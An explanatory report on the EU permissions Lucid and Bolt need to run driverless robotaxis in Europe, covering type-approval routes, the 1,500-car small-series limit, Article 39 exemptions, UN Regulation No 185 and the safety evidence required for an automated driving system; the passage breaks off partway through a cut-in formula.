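# The approvals Lucid and Bolt need to run driverless ride services in Europe

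## What Lucid and Bolt plan, and the permissions a driverless taxi needs

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody driving it. Browning (2026) reported in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* that Zagreb became the first European city to offer fully driverless rides to the general public only in August 2026. To run a robotaxi service, a company needs permissions from several authorities. The European Union (EU) writes the technical rules for cars, national governments decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads, and local authorities handle much of taxi licensing and kerb use.

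Lucid and Bolt now propose to go through this process on a large scale. Lucid is a Californian electric car maker. Bolt is an Estonian company that runs a ride-hailing app and other shared transport in more than 850 cities.

### The announcement and what has followed

On 17 September 2026, Lucid and Bolt announced a partnership under which Bolt "aims to deploy" at least 25,000 autonomous Lucid vehicles across major European cities (Lucid, 2026). Lucid will build the cars on its Midsize platform, the shared base for its upcoming cheaper models. The companies expect to use Hyperion, a set of computers and sensors that the chipmaker Nvidia designed for self-driving cars. Bolt intends to own and operate the fleet, and it wants 100,000 automated vehicles by 2035, according to Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026). The Lucid cars would make up a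 quarter of that number.

The announcement included no purchase order, price or launch date. The companies referred to "major European cities" without naming any, and they did not say in September whose software would drive the cars.

On 21 October, Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack as its self-driving software. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the two companies will tune the software for European driving and that Bolt plans to put it into other makers' cars later. They will begin in Madrid in 2027 with cars that collect driving data and at first carry no riders, which still requires regulators' approval. Germany and France are the next key markets. Spain, Germany and France still have no date for a first paid ride.

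The car is also late. Lucid had planned to start producing the Cosmos, its first Midsize model, in late 2026, but its chief executive, Silvio Napoli, told investors in November that production is now due in the second half of 2027 (Potter, *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser*). Bolt has not said which Lucid model it will use in Madrid. Unless it waits until late in the year, it will probably have to start with pre-production cars or a different Lucid model.

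A large Midsize fleet is therefore unlikely before 2028. If Bolt began service at the start of that year and wanted all 25,000 cars on the road by the end of 2035, it would have to add an average of about 3,100 a year. The companies have published no such schedule, but the rate matters because one of the EU's approval routes limits annual registrations.

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, has committed more to Lucid than Bolt has. Lucid first described a plan for 20,000 or more cars over six years, with a driving system from the Silicon Valley company Nuro. In April 2026 Uber raised the planned number of cars to at least 35,000 and its total investment in Lucid to $500 million, according to O'Melveny (2026), the law firm that advised Lucid. Bolt has announced no comparable investment.

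Accounts differ on where the Uber cars will go. Browning describes a programme for the United States, while O'Melveny calls the fleet global, and Lucid is looking at Europe for its large Gravity SUV, according to Stocktwits' *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe*. European authorities might then have to assess two Lucid robotaxis with different driving software, and approval of one would not cover the other.

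Bolt also agreed with the carmaker Stellantis in December 2025 to bring driverless vehicles to its European network. The two plan to move from prototypes to pilot fleets and then to larger numbers, with a first production target of 2029, Just Auto reported. In June 2026 they added Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of driving systems, for a test programme in Luxembourg with a midsize van. Bolt's 100,000 vehicles will therefore probably be a mix of makes and driving systems, and an approval for one combination does not carry over to another.

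### What Level 4 means

Lucid and Bolt are aiming for Level 4 on the driving automation scale published by the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over. The hardware and software that do this driving are called the automated driving system (ADS). The conditions the ADS is designed to work in, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain (ODD).

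Suppose Bolt opened a service in central Madrid. The ODD might cover the streets inside the M-30 ring road, at speeds up to 50 km/h, day and night, in rain but not in snow. A passenger inside the ring who wanted to go to the airport, which is outside it, would have to take another car. If snow began to fall during a trip, the ADS would have to detect that it was leaving its ODD and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, in a place where it endangers nobody. The ADS could not rely on the passenger to take over, because the passenger might be asleep or too young to drive.

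Supervised driver assistance, or Level 2, still needs a driver, even when a good system steers, brakes and changes lanes for a whole city trip. The person in the driver's seat must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. Lucid (2025) plans to offer its midsize cars first with "eyes-on" assistance, which it markets as "L2++", and later with Level 4 automation for private buyers. Mercedes-Benz, which also works with Nvidia, expects German approval soon for a system that assists the driver from door to door in cities, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). Such an approval would do little for Bolt, because the authority will have assessed the system with an attentive human driver, and a robotaxi must be shown to be safe without one.

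Hyperion is hardware, not a complete ADS. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, carmakers can pair it with Alpamayo or with their own code. In the Uber robotaxi, for example, Lucid installs a computer from the Hyperion family, and Nuro supplies the system that drives. So until October, Lucid and Bolt had chosen the computers and sensors for their cars but had no complete ADS that an authority could have examined.

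### Who does what

An ordinary taxi driver holds a driving licence, watches the road, looks after the car and is responsible for most of what goes wrong. In a driverless service, several companies share these duties, and authorities need to know which company has each one. The table lists the current roles in the Lucid–Bolt plan.

| Role | What the holder does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle manufacturer | Builds the car and answers for its conformity with the approved design | Lucid |
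| ADS developer | Writes and updates the driving software and produces evidence that it is safe | Nvidia, with Bolt helping to adapt the software to Europe |
| Fleet owner | Buys, registers and insures the cars | Bolt, by its stated intention |
| Operator | Runs the service from day to day, including charging, repairs and response to incidents | Bolt, by its stated intention |
| Remote supervisor | Watches over the cars from a distance and steps in when one is stuck | Not yet named |
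| Ride-hailing platform | Takes bookings and payments | Bolt |

The first two rows don't show which company will apply for approval as the manufacturer. Lucid and Bolt have said they will develop a platform that is *ready* for an ADS. This usually means a car with backup braking, steering and power, and places for the sensors, to which the driving system is added later. The authority, however, has to approve the finished car with its ADS. One company must sign the application as manufacturer and take responsibility for software that Nvidia wrote and Bolt helped to tune. Lucid is the natural candidate, but the companies have not said publicly that it will be the one. The choice determines who must open the software to inspection and who pays for a recall.

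Remote supervision is the role most clearly still unfilled. German law requires driverless cars to have a technical supervisor, who monitors them remotely and can approve a manoeuvre or switch a car off. Bolt could employ supervisors itself or hire a contractor. Either way, it would need trained staff, a control room and reliable data links before the first car carried a passenger. With 25,000 cars, the cost would depend heavily on how many vehicles one supervisor can look after.

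The plan would also change Bolt's business. In most of its ride-hailing markets, Bolt connects passengers with drivers who bring their own cars and, where the law demands it, their own licences. As owner and operator, Bolt would have to hold many of those permissions itself. Its app gives it customers and a working relationship with many city halls, but not the right to run a fleet. Uber's agreement with Lucid is more flexible, since it allows either Uber or outside fleet companies to own and operate the cars.

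### The six permissions

A driverless taxi service in an EU country needs roughly the following permissions, in this order. Some countries merge two of the steps or give them other names.

1. Approval of the vehicle and its ADS. The usual form is type approval, an authority's certificate that a vehicle type meets the technical rules, so that each car built to it can be registered. The EU writes the rules. A national approval authority applies them, and the manufacturer may choose which country's authority to ask.
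2. Registration of each car. The state decides, through its registration offices, and the owner applies. The owner must also show that the car is insured.
3. Permission to drive without a driver. This is a matter for the state, because traffic law is national. An EU type approval does not oblige a government to let the car drive itself on public roads.
4. Approval of the area in which the cars will run. A national or regional authority decides, often after hearing the city. It checks whether the ADS can cope with these particular streets, so the area has to lie within the ODD.
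5. A passenger transport licence, which a company needs in order to carry people for money. National law sets the conditions, and in many countries a local or regional office issues the licence. Lawmakers mostly wrote these rules for businesses with human drivers.
6. Arrangements with the city on such things as stopping places, depots, chargers and access to restricted streets. The city decides, within the powers that national law gives it.

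The United Kingdom is outside the EU system and has its own legislation for approval, driverless operation and passenger service.

The work depends more on the number of countries and cities than on the number of cars. Lucid could in principle obtain the first approval once for a whole type and use it in every EU country, although a significant change to the car or its software would require going back to the authority. Each of the 25,000 cars must be registered, but this is routine once the type has its certificate. Steps 3 to 6 slow down a plan for "major European cities", because Bolt must repeat step 3 in every country and most of the others in every city or region. A refusal at any of these steps stops the service in that place, however good the car is. A list of cities would therefore be more useful than the figure of 25,000 for judging how realistic the plan is.

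### Why a test permit is not enough

When a company's first permit in a European country makes the news, it is often a test permit, which lets the developer find out whether its ADS works on real roads. Before a state allows a commercial service without drivers, it wants evidence that the system works.

A test permit typically names particular cars, a set of roads and an end date, and it commonly requires a trained person who can take control at once. The cars may be prototypes without type approval. Authorities accept this because the fleet is small and someone is watching each car. Neither reason would apply to thousands of driverless taxis, so a company cannot simply ask for a test permit that covers more cars.

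California has a permit partway between the two. Stocktwits reported that Nuro holds a Drivered Pilot Permit from the state's utilities commission, which lets it carry passengers in test vehicles on public roads with a safety driver on board. A passenger might well mistake such a ride for a working robotaxi service, but Nuro needs further permission before it can remove the safety driver.

Bolt's European projects are at an earlier stage. In Luxembourg, the partners want to reach "driverless readiness" by the end of the pilot, according to Pony.ai's announcement, *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*. The companies would judge that readiness themselves, and an approval authority would still have to make its own assessment. Similarly, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is testing in Munich well before the German launch it plans for late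 2027.

The Madrid programme will start without passengers. Lambert reported that Kay Stepper, who heads Lucid's technology subsidiary, called the data collection one of "the first steps" towards autonomous mobility in Europe. Permission to collect data in Madrid would let Bolt and Nvidia gather evidence about European junctions, road markings and driving habits that they will need for the first approval on the list, but it would not allow them to sell driverless rides.

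## Choosing the route to vehicle approval in the EU

Before applying, Lucid has to choose among several kinds of approval under EU law, which differ in how many cars they cover and in how many countries they apply. For a robotaxi, the practical choice today is EU small-series approval, which allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year across the Union. Regulators have written part of the rules that could replace that limit, but so far the EU has lifted it only for cars that park themselves.

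### One approval for every member state

The basic law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state. A technical service tests cars that represent the type, and the authority checks that the factory can build every car to the approved design. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate for the type. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, stating that the car matches the approved type. The owner can use this certificate to register the car in any EU country.

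Article 6 forbids the other 26 countries to prohibit, restrict or impede the sale or registration of a vehicle that complies. They can step in afterwards if their own inspectors find that the vehicle breaks the rules or presents a serious risk, but they must normally first require the company to correct the problem. If the company fails to do so, or if the danger is urgent, a country can ban sales or order a recall on its own territory. It must then notify the other countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive. If nobody objects within a month, the other countries must take similar measures; otherwise, the Commission decides.

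A government that opposes robotaxis therefore can't keep them out by refusing to register them, but it can still restrict them through its traffic law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the technical rules for automated driving systems, leaves member states free to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic.

Lucid has to choose its approval authority carefully, because one authority decides for the whole EU. Lucid may file only one application for each vehicle type. If the authority refuses the application or Lucid withdraws it, Lucid cannot take the same type to another country. Nor can it reapply with a new name or a small modification, because an authority must reject an application when the changes are too small to make a new type. An authority must also refuse a car that meets every rule but still presents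 a serious safety risk.

This gives Lucid a strong reason to talk to the authority long before it files. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, examined Tesla's supervised driving system on its test track and on public roads for more than a year and a half before approving it. In the United States, Lucid's home market, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later, as RDW explains.

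The regulation also helps settle who signs the application. It defines the manufacturer as the company responsible for all aspects of the approval, whether or not that company took part in every stage of design and construction. Lucid could therefore apply for approval of a car whose driving software came from Nvidia. But the authority and its technical service can demand access to any software and algorithms they consider necessary, so Lucid would need a contract requiring Nvidia to give them that access.

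### The routes compared

| Route | Main condition | Where it is valid | Number of cars | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval, unlimited series | The car meets every rule on the EU's full list, which has no entry for robotaxis | Whole EU | No limit | The chosen authority |
| EU small series | The car meets a list with some exemptions, and its ADS meets Regulation 2022/1426 | Whole EU | 1,500 registrations per type per year, for the whole EU | The chosen authority |
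| National small series | The car meets national requirements wherever the country waives EU ones | The granting country, and others that accept it | An annual limit per type in each country | The granting authority, and any other country that finds the requirements not equivalent |
| EU individual approval | The single car meets a separate EU list | Whole EU | One car per approval | The authority that receives the application |
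| National individual approval | The single car meets national requirements wherever the country waives EU ones | The granting country, and others that accept it | One car per approval | As for national small series |
| Article 39 exemption | The technology conflicts with an existing rule but is at least as safe | The granting country and those that accept it, then the whole EU if the Commission authorises it | No fixed limit, but the Commission may set one | The chosen authority, other countries for their own territory, and the Commission after a vote of member states |

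Carmakers normally use full approval to bring a model to market, and Lucid could use it for a Midsize car with a human driver. The car could include driver assistance, for which the Commission added an entry to the full list in 2026. Lucid cannot use full approval for a car that carries passengers through a city with nobody driving.

Fully automated vehicles have been eligible for EU small-series approval since 2022. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) adapted the approval lists and the small-series limits for them, and Regulation 2022/1426 supplied the technical rules for the ADS. That regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. Bolt's service would fall into the first category. The vehicle may be dual-mode, meaning either a person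 or the ADS can drive it.

The robotaxi would need one approval for its ADS and another for the whole vehicle. Lucid must support the ADS application with extensive safety evidence, which the next section describes. Once Lucid has both approvals, every member state must register the cars, up to a total of 1,500 a year across the EU.

National small series approval gives a country more freedom, because it can waive EU requirements if it has set its own alternatives. The approval is valid only in that country, but Lucid could ask the approval authority to send it to other countries. They have two months to respond, and a country that doesn't respond is treated as having accepted. A country can refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the national requirements are not equivalent to its own. Each country has its own annual limit on vehicles, so the total grows with the number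 of countries that accept. This route could suit a launch in one country, but for a fleet across Europe Lucid would have to manage a separate small quota in each country, and possibly a dispute about equivalence in each.

Individual approval covers one car at a time. The owner may apply, so Bolt could do this without Lucid. There is no annual limit, but the paperwork is an obstacle. The fleet would need an average of 3,100 cars a year from 2028 to 2035, so Bolt would have to obtain about 60 approvals every week. The route makes more sense for prototypes, and the regulation expressly lets a manufacturer seek individual approval for those it uses on the road in a specific test programme.

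### Article 39 and the Tesla case

Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 covers new technology that does not fit vehicle rules written before it existed. The manufacturer must explain which rule the technology conflicts with and why, and prove with test results that the vehicle is at least as safe and as clean as the rule requires.

The authority needs the Commission's authorisation to grant an EU-wide exemption. While the Commission decides, the authority may issue a provisional approval for its own country, and other countries may accept it for theirs. If the Commission agrees, the approval becomes valid across the EU for at least 36 months, possibly with a limit on the number of vehicles. If it refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Cars built before then can still go on the road in the countries that had accepted the provisional approval.

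Tesla is now going through this process. Its Tesla Assisted Driving system, first called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* classifies it as Level 2. RDW granted the provisional approval in April 2026. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted it by 12 June, according to the European Transport Safety Council's letter *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Finland followed in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026).

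The EU-wide decision has taken longer. It depends on the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where member states vote on the Commission's draft rules. According to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), two meetings passed without a vote, and the Commission postponed the next from 1 to 15 December. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch lead. Italy was the most populous of them to begin a rollout. EU-wide approval requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population.

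A vote might not take place even on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi wrote in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission wants safety-related changes to the system before granting EU-wide approval. In September, ETSC (2026) asked governments to reject two of the system's speed functions, one of which it says breaches UN and EU rules.

ETSC also objects to the procedure itself, and this objection would apply to a robotaxi too. Once the Commission authorises an exemption, Article 40 obliges it to start adapting the rules to the new technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that a vote on one company's product therefore sets policy for the whole industry, in private and without a formal hearing for outsiders.

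Article 39 is not limited to driver assistance, so Lucid could in principle ask for an exemption for a Level 4 car. This is the only type-approval route under current law that might allow more than 1,500 cars of a robotaxi model a year across the EU. RDW mentions one earlier case, Ford's hands-free motorway system, but that too relies on an attentive driver. Lucid would have to prove equivalent safety with nobody at the wheel, and the governments it must convince have not decided after eight months on a system that keeps a driver responsible. Even if the Commission authorised the exemption, it could cap the number of cars.

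The provisional stage might be more useful to Bolt. If one authority approved the cars and a few others accepted that approval, Bolt could use them in several countries without waiting for the committee. Bolt would have to accept that a later refusal in Brussels could stop new cars within six months.

### The EU has lifted the limit only for parking

The Commission expected the small-series limit to end sooner. When it adopted the ADS rules in August 2022, it planned to have requirements ready by July 2024 for fully automated vehicles "produced in unlimited series". It missed that date, and its first step, in March 2026, covered only automated valet parking, in which a driver gets out at a drop-off point and the car finds a space on its own.

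Two acts were necessary. The first, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), sets extra technical requirements for valet parking. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. The regulation entered into force on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The second, the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), added valet parking to the full list of requirements for unlimited series. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 2 June and took effect 20 days later.

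Neither act adds an entry for driverless passenger transport, so a Bolt robotaxi still falls under small-series approval. The new rules might let its cars park themselves at a depot but would not let them pick up passengers across town.

The European Commission began with valet parking because, it noted, those systems were ready for large-scale production and new UN rules on steering and braking had made it possible for dual-mode vehicles to meet the EU's full requirements. Even so, it considered additional safety requirements and test scenarios necessary before it could remove the limit. Robotaxis travel faster and meet far more kinds of traffic, so the Commission will probably want additional requirements for them as well. It wrote that it was lifting the limit "starting with" parking, which implies that other uses will follow, but it gave no date.

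### UN Regulation No 185

The next step may come from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations forum, WP.29, writes technical rules that the EU and many other countries use for approvals. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The regulation covers passenger cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

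Earlier UN rules mostly prescribe tests that a vehicle passes or fails. This one relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a structured argument that the ADS is safe, and monitoring after launch. A co-chair of the drafting group explained this approach in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*. Lucid and Nvidia could prepare one body of evidence for several markets, although each market would still apply its own procedure.

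An ADS regulation alone is not enough, because dozens of older rules were written for vehicles with a human driver. In March 2026 France's representative presented a list of 93 amendments to existing UN regulations, which WP.29 aimed to adopt in June. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) describes a proposal to change the steering rules in UN Regulation No 79 so that authorities can approve vehicles with an ADS, including those with no manual controls. At the end of 2025 WP.29 was formally reviewing the proposal. The work is further along for dual-mode cars; the EU's valet parking rules already refer to steering and braking requirements that such cars can meet.

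A new UN regulation normally enters into force a little over six months after its adoption, once countries have had time to object. Regulation No 185 will therefore probably enter into force in early 2027. The amendments to older rules will take effect on dates that depend on when WP.29 adopted each of them.

Even then, Lucid will not be able to use Regulation No 185 straight away for an unlimited series of robotaxis in the EU. Under Article 57 of Regulation 2018/858, a UN regulation becomes part of the EU's approval requirements when the EU applies it and lists it in Annex II, which the Commission has to amend through a delegated act. The Commission's latest act on the subject, Regulation 2026/1188, dates from March 2026, three months before the UN vote. It does not include Regulation No 185 among the UN rules that the EU recognises as equivalent to its own. As of early December 2026, no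 later act appears to have added it.

Valet parking gives a rough idea of how long the formal steps take. The Commission adopted the technical requirements on 3 March 2026, and the amended list took effect less than four months later, on 22 June. Agreeing on the requirements took longer. If the Commission built on Regulation No 185, it could start from a text that European governments helped to negotiate, and full approval for robotaxis seems possible in 2028 or 2029. But the Commission has not published a timetable for this, and it missed its last one by years.

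### The vehicle omnibus

The European Parliament is considering a package of changes to vehicle law called the vehicle omnibus. Three committees backed their version on 4 November 2026, by 105 votes to 39 with 21 abstentions. The draft would make countries recognise each other's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles and set common minimum requirements for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

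None of the reported changes affects the annual limit of 1,500 cars. The omnibus instead addresses Bolt's need to seek permission for driverless operation country by country. If a strong version of the proposal became law, an authorisation from one country might allow operation in others, and Bolt could launch in more cities with less repeated work. Its cars in all those cities would still count towards the same annual limit.

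The text is also at an early stage. The full Parliament expects to vote on its negotiating position in December and can begin talks with the member states' governments only after that vote. The final text could differ a good deal from the committees' draft.

No measure now in force lifts the limit for robotaxis, and no published proposal, including the omnibus as reported, would clearly do so. The most likely way to lift it is for the Commission to amend the full list again, as it did for parking.

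### What the limit means for 25,000 cars

At 1,500 registrations a year, Bolt would need 17 calendar years to register 25,000 cars of one type. If the first cars went on the road in 2028, the last would follow in 2044. By the end of 2035, Bolt could have registered at most 12,000, less than half its target.

The table assumes that registrations start in 2028 and that Bolt uses the full quota every year.

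| Vehicle types | Most cars per year | Most cars by the end of 2035 | Year in which the total reaches 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,500 | 12,000 | 2044 |
| Two | 3,000 | 24,000 | 2036 |
| Three | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2033 |

Two types would bring Bolt close, but only if Lucid had both approved and in production at the start of 2028. Its first Midsize model is not due until the second half of 2027, so this is unlikely. If the second type arrived in 2030, the total by the end of 2035 would be 21,000.

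These figures are also too generous, because the limit applies to new registrations, not to the cars in service at one time. Robotaxis drive many more hours a day than private cars, and Bolt will have to replace them, with every replacement counting toward the quota. If a robotaxi lasts six years, a fleet of one type could never exceed 9,000 cars, because at that size all 1,500 new cars each year would replace old ones. With two types, the ceiling would be 18,000. Bolt could keep 25,000 cars of a single type on the road only if each lasted almost 17 years.

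The limit is not a serious problem for a launch. Bolt could place 150 new cars a year in each of ten cities, which is enough to run a real service and find out whether people use it. Cars that Bolt registers in the United Kingdom would not count towards the EU total. The limit becomes a problem when a service succeeds and the company wants to expand it quickly.

How quickly Bolt would have to add cars depends heavily on when the EU lifts the limit. If unlimited approval became available at the start of 2030, after two years at 1,500 cars a year, Bolt would need to add about 3,700 a year to reach 25,000 by the end of 2035. If it became available at the start of 2033, Bolt would need to add more than 5,800 a year. Bolt could fill part of its wider target of 100,000 automated vehicles with other makes, such as those from its agreement with Stellantis, since each would have its own quota.

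### What counts as a separate type

Each type has its own quota, so the number of cars Lucid can register depends on how the law defines a type. Under Annex I of Regulation 2018/858, passenger cars belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's company name and the design and assembly of the essential parts of the body. Differences such as the number of driven axles create variants within the type, and differences in weight, motor power or number of seats create versions. All variants and versions of a type share one quota, so Lucid would not gain another 1,500 registrations by offering Bolt a robotaxi with a stronger motor or an extra seat.

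Two models on the Midsize platform would normally be two types if their bodies clearly differ, even though they share batteries, motors and software. The annex makes an exception for a manufacturer that uses the same floor and front structure under different bodies, such as a saloon and a coupé. Those cars "may be considered" one type if the manufacturer supplies the evidence. This seems to be an option meant to save carmakers work, so Lucid could probably decline it and apply for two types, but it would then have to build two robotaxis and take each through approval.

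These criteria don't include the driving system, so vehicles with different software could count as one type. If Uber used the same model as Bolt in Europe, but with Nuro's software instead of Nvidia's, the two fleets would have the same manufacturer and body. On a plain reading, they would be one type and have to share the same 1,500 registrations.

Lucid also wants to sell its Midsize cars to private buyers, presumably more than 1,500 a year in Europe. If the robotaxi belonged to the same type as the private car, there would be too many cars of that type to count as a small series.

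The regulation leaves some room to avoid this. It defines a type as a group of vehicles that share "at least" the listed features, so a manufacturer could argue that the driverless cars form a narrower type, with the ADS as an additional shared feature. The same argument would put Bolt's cars and Uber's in separate types. But the authority must reject a new type designation if the differences are too small, and it would decide whether an ADS is enough of a difference.

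Another possibility is multi-stage approval, which EU law provides for vehicles that one company builds and another completes or converts. If a different company installed the driving system and applied as manufacturer of the finished robotaxi, the type would be distinct from Lucid's own because it would carry that company's name. That company would also take on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities, including those for safety defects. Bolt or a specialist converter might hesitate to accept them for a car and software that others designed. Lucid should settle the question with its chosen authority before it files, because the answer affects how large the fleet can be and who should apply.

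### Keeping or removing the steering wheel

A robotaxi can keep its steering wheel and pedals as a dual-mode vehicle, or it can be built without them. Both designs are eligible for EU small-series approval, but they differ in which other rules apply and how soon each could move to unlimited series.

A dual-mode car has to satisfy the rules for human drivers whenever a person is driving. For example, the small-series list, as the European Commission amended it in 2026, requires a system that warns distracted drivers in manual mode but not in fully automated mode. Lucid would have to pay for such equipment in a car that seldom has a driver. However, it could base the robotaxi closely on a model it already builds for private buyers and use steering and braking rules that regulators have adapted to dual-mode vehicles.

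A car without controls gives passengers more space and leaves nothing for them to grab during a trip. But many vehicle rules were written for cars with somebody behind a wheel. Even the EU's definition of a passenger car refers to seats "in addition to the driver's seating position". Exemptions can resolve such mismatches for cars approved in small series. To approve these cars in unlimited numbers, the EU would need the amended UN steering rules and matching changes to its own list. Cars without a wheel will therefore probably have to wait longer than cars with one for approval in unlimited numbers.

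The wheel also matters in daily operation. If the ADS fails or a road closure takes the car outside its ODD, an employee can drive a dual-mode car back to the depot, whereas a car without controls may need a tow truck. A safety driver can also use the controls during the first tests in a new city.

Finally, a steering wheel would let Bolt use its cars even if the rules change slowly. Lucid can obtain full approval for a human-driven Midsize car, and Bolt could run any number of these as ordinary taxis, subject to local licences. To make them driverless later, Lucid would first have to go back to the approval authority with the changed car, so a software download alone would not be enough.

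## Proving to the approval authority that the driving system is safe

Some of the European Commission's requirements for the ADS in Regulation 2022/1426 are precise enough to check on a test track, such as how closely another car may cut in before a collision no longer counts against the robotaxi. The applicant must also show that the car is no more dangerous than a comparable vehicle with a human driver, which is the central requirement and much harder to measure.

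Lucid, as the likely applicant, would submit its documents in three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A longer package explains the design and the safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the car safe in normal operation and when something fails. Lucid can keep the detailed hazard analyses as trade secrets, but the authority may inspect them, for example at the engineers' offices.

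### What goes into the file

The file begins with a description of the ADS and its ODD. Lucid would have to list the sensors, computers and software, draw the connections between them and explain how the system perceives traffic and chooses a manoeuvre. The ADS must recognise the limits of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. Vague wording would hurt the applicant, because any condition that the description leaves out counts as outside the ODD under the Commission's guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) for its Joint Research Centre.

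The ODD also includes locations. A second addendum to that guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), explains that a manufacturer must have the approval amended when it adds a location, which may require further tests. The manufacturer needs evidence that the ADS obeys the traffic rules of every EU country in the ODD, although the authority doesn't have to test in each one. If Lucid obtained approval for Madrid and Bolt then wanted to open in Munich, Lucid would have to return to the same authority with evidence about German roads and rules.

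In ordinary traffic, the ADS must keep safe speeds and distances, anticipate what other road users will do and avoid holding them up. It must respond to road works, ambulances and police officers directing traffic. In an emergency, it must brake or steer to avoid any reasonably foreseeable collision. If it cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk, it must not choose between people by their personal characteristics or rank its passengers' lives above those of people outside the vehicle.

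When the car reaches the edge of its ODD, or a fault prevents it from driving on, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must stop in the safest possible place and should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², which from 50 km/h means stopping in about 24 metres. It may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. The tests must also confirm that the car does not block traffic with too many such stops, because a cautious system could stop whenever it was uncertain.

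The regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" but does not require one. The operator can tell the car to stop, change its route or, while it is standing still, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. After an emergency stop, the operator can request that the ADS move the car to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive the car. If Lucid's safety concept relies on an operator, the car needs cameras inside and out, a way for passengers to call for help, and doors that the operator can open remotely. Lucid must also show what happens when the connection drops or nobody answers.

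The car must record certain events, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and requests for remote help, each with its time, position and software version. The Commission recommends room for 2,500 entries, which it equates with six months of use. That is about 14 entries a day. A robotaxi that runs all day may well produce more, and once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, so Lucid would be wise to install more storage than recommended.

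Lucid must submit an operating manual with its application, and the authority attaches it to the certificate. The manual must tell the owner, the service operator, remote staff, passengers and public authorities what to do, and it covers maintenance, restrictions on use and the response to failures. Because the manual depends on how Bolt will run the service, Bolt needs to design its depots and control room, at least in outline, before the approval.

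Finally, the authority must audit the manufacturer's safety management system and issue a certificate, valid for up to three years, before it can approve the ADS. The auditors check that the company has working processes for designing and testing the system, correcting faults and monitoring cars on the road. They also check that the people responsible for cybersecurity and for driving safety talk to each other, and that the company arranges regular independent internal audits.

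### How the authority checks it

The authority cannot repeat years of development work, so it makes spot checks. Its assessors, or those of its technical service, examine whether the safety argument is logical and whether the company did what the documents describe. They may trace a hazard, such as a cyclist hidden by a bus, to the part of the design that deals with it, or ask what would happen if a component, such as a front camera, failed.

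Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because a computer can run thousands of variations of a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. But a simulated car may brake better than a real one, or a simulated camera may see more in the rain than a real one would. The applicant must therefore compare the simulation with physical tests, state the conditions in which it is valid and estimate its errors. Ciuffo and colleagues advise in the 2025 addendum that the authority should approve the simulation tools before the manufacturer uses their results as evidence. Simulation cannot replace the required physical tests.

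On the track, the car must keep its lane for at least five minutes, change lanes, follow a braking vehicle and avoid dummies of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. It should not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something harmless, such as a manhole cover. The assessors then introduce faults to see whether the car reacts as described in the file. On public roads, they check how the car handles junctions, roundabouts and road works, and whether it obeys traffic rules.

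It is less clear how many of these tests the authority has to attend. The regulation requires it to "conduct or witness" at least the listed tests that are relevant to the ODD. In 2025, Ciuffo and colleagues interpreted this more loosely, with the manufacturer performing most of the tests and the authority selecting which ones to run or watch. Their guidance is voluntary, and the regulation prevails if the two conflict. A strict authority could insist on attending all the listed tests, which would lengthen the test campaign, so Lucid should settle this point early.

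### A car cuts in at city speed

Annex III of the regulation gives a formula for the moment when another road user moves into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi must avoid a collision if

TTC ≥ v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

The symbols have these meanings:

- TTC is the time to collision in seconds, if neither vehicle changed speed. The clock starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm inside the lane.
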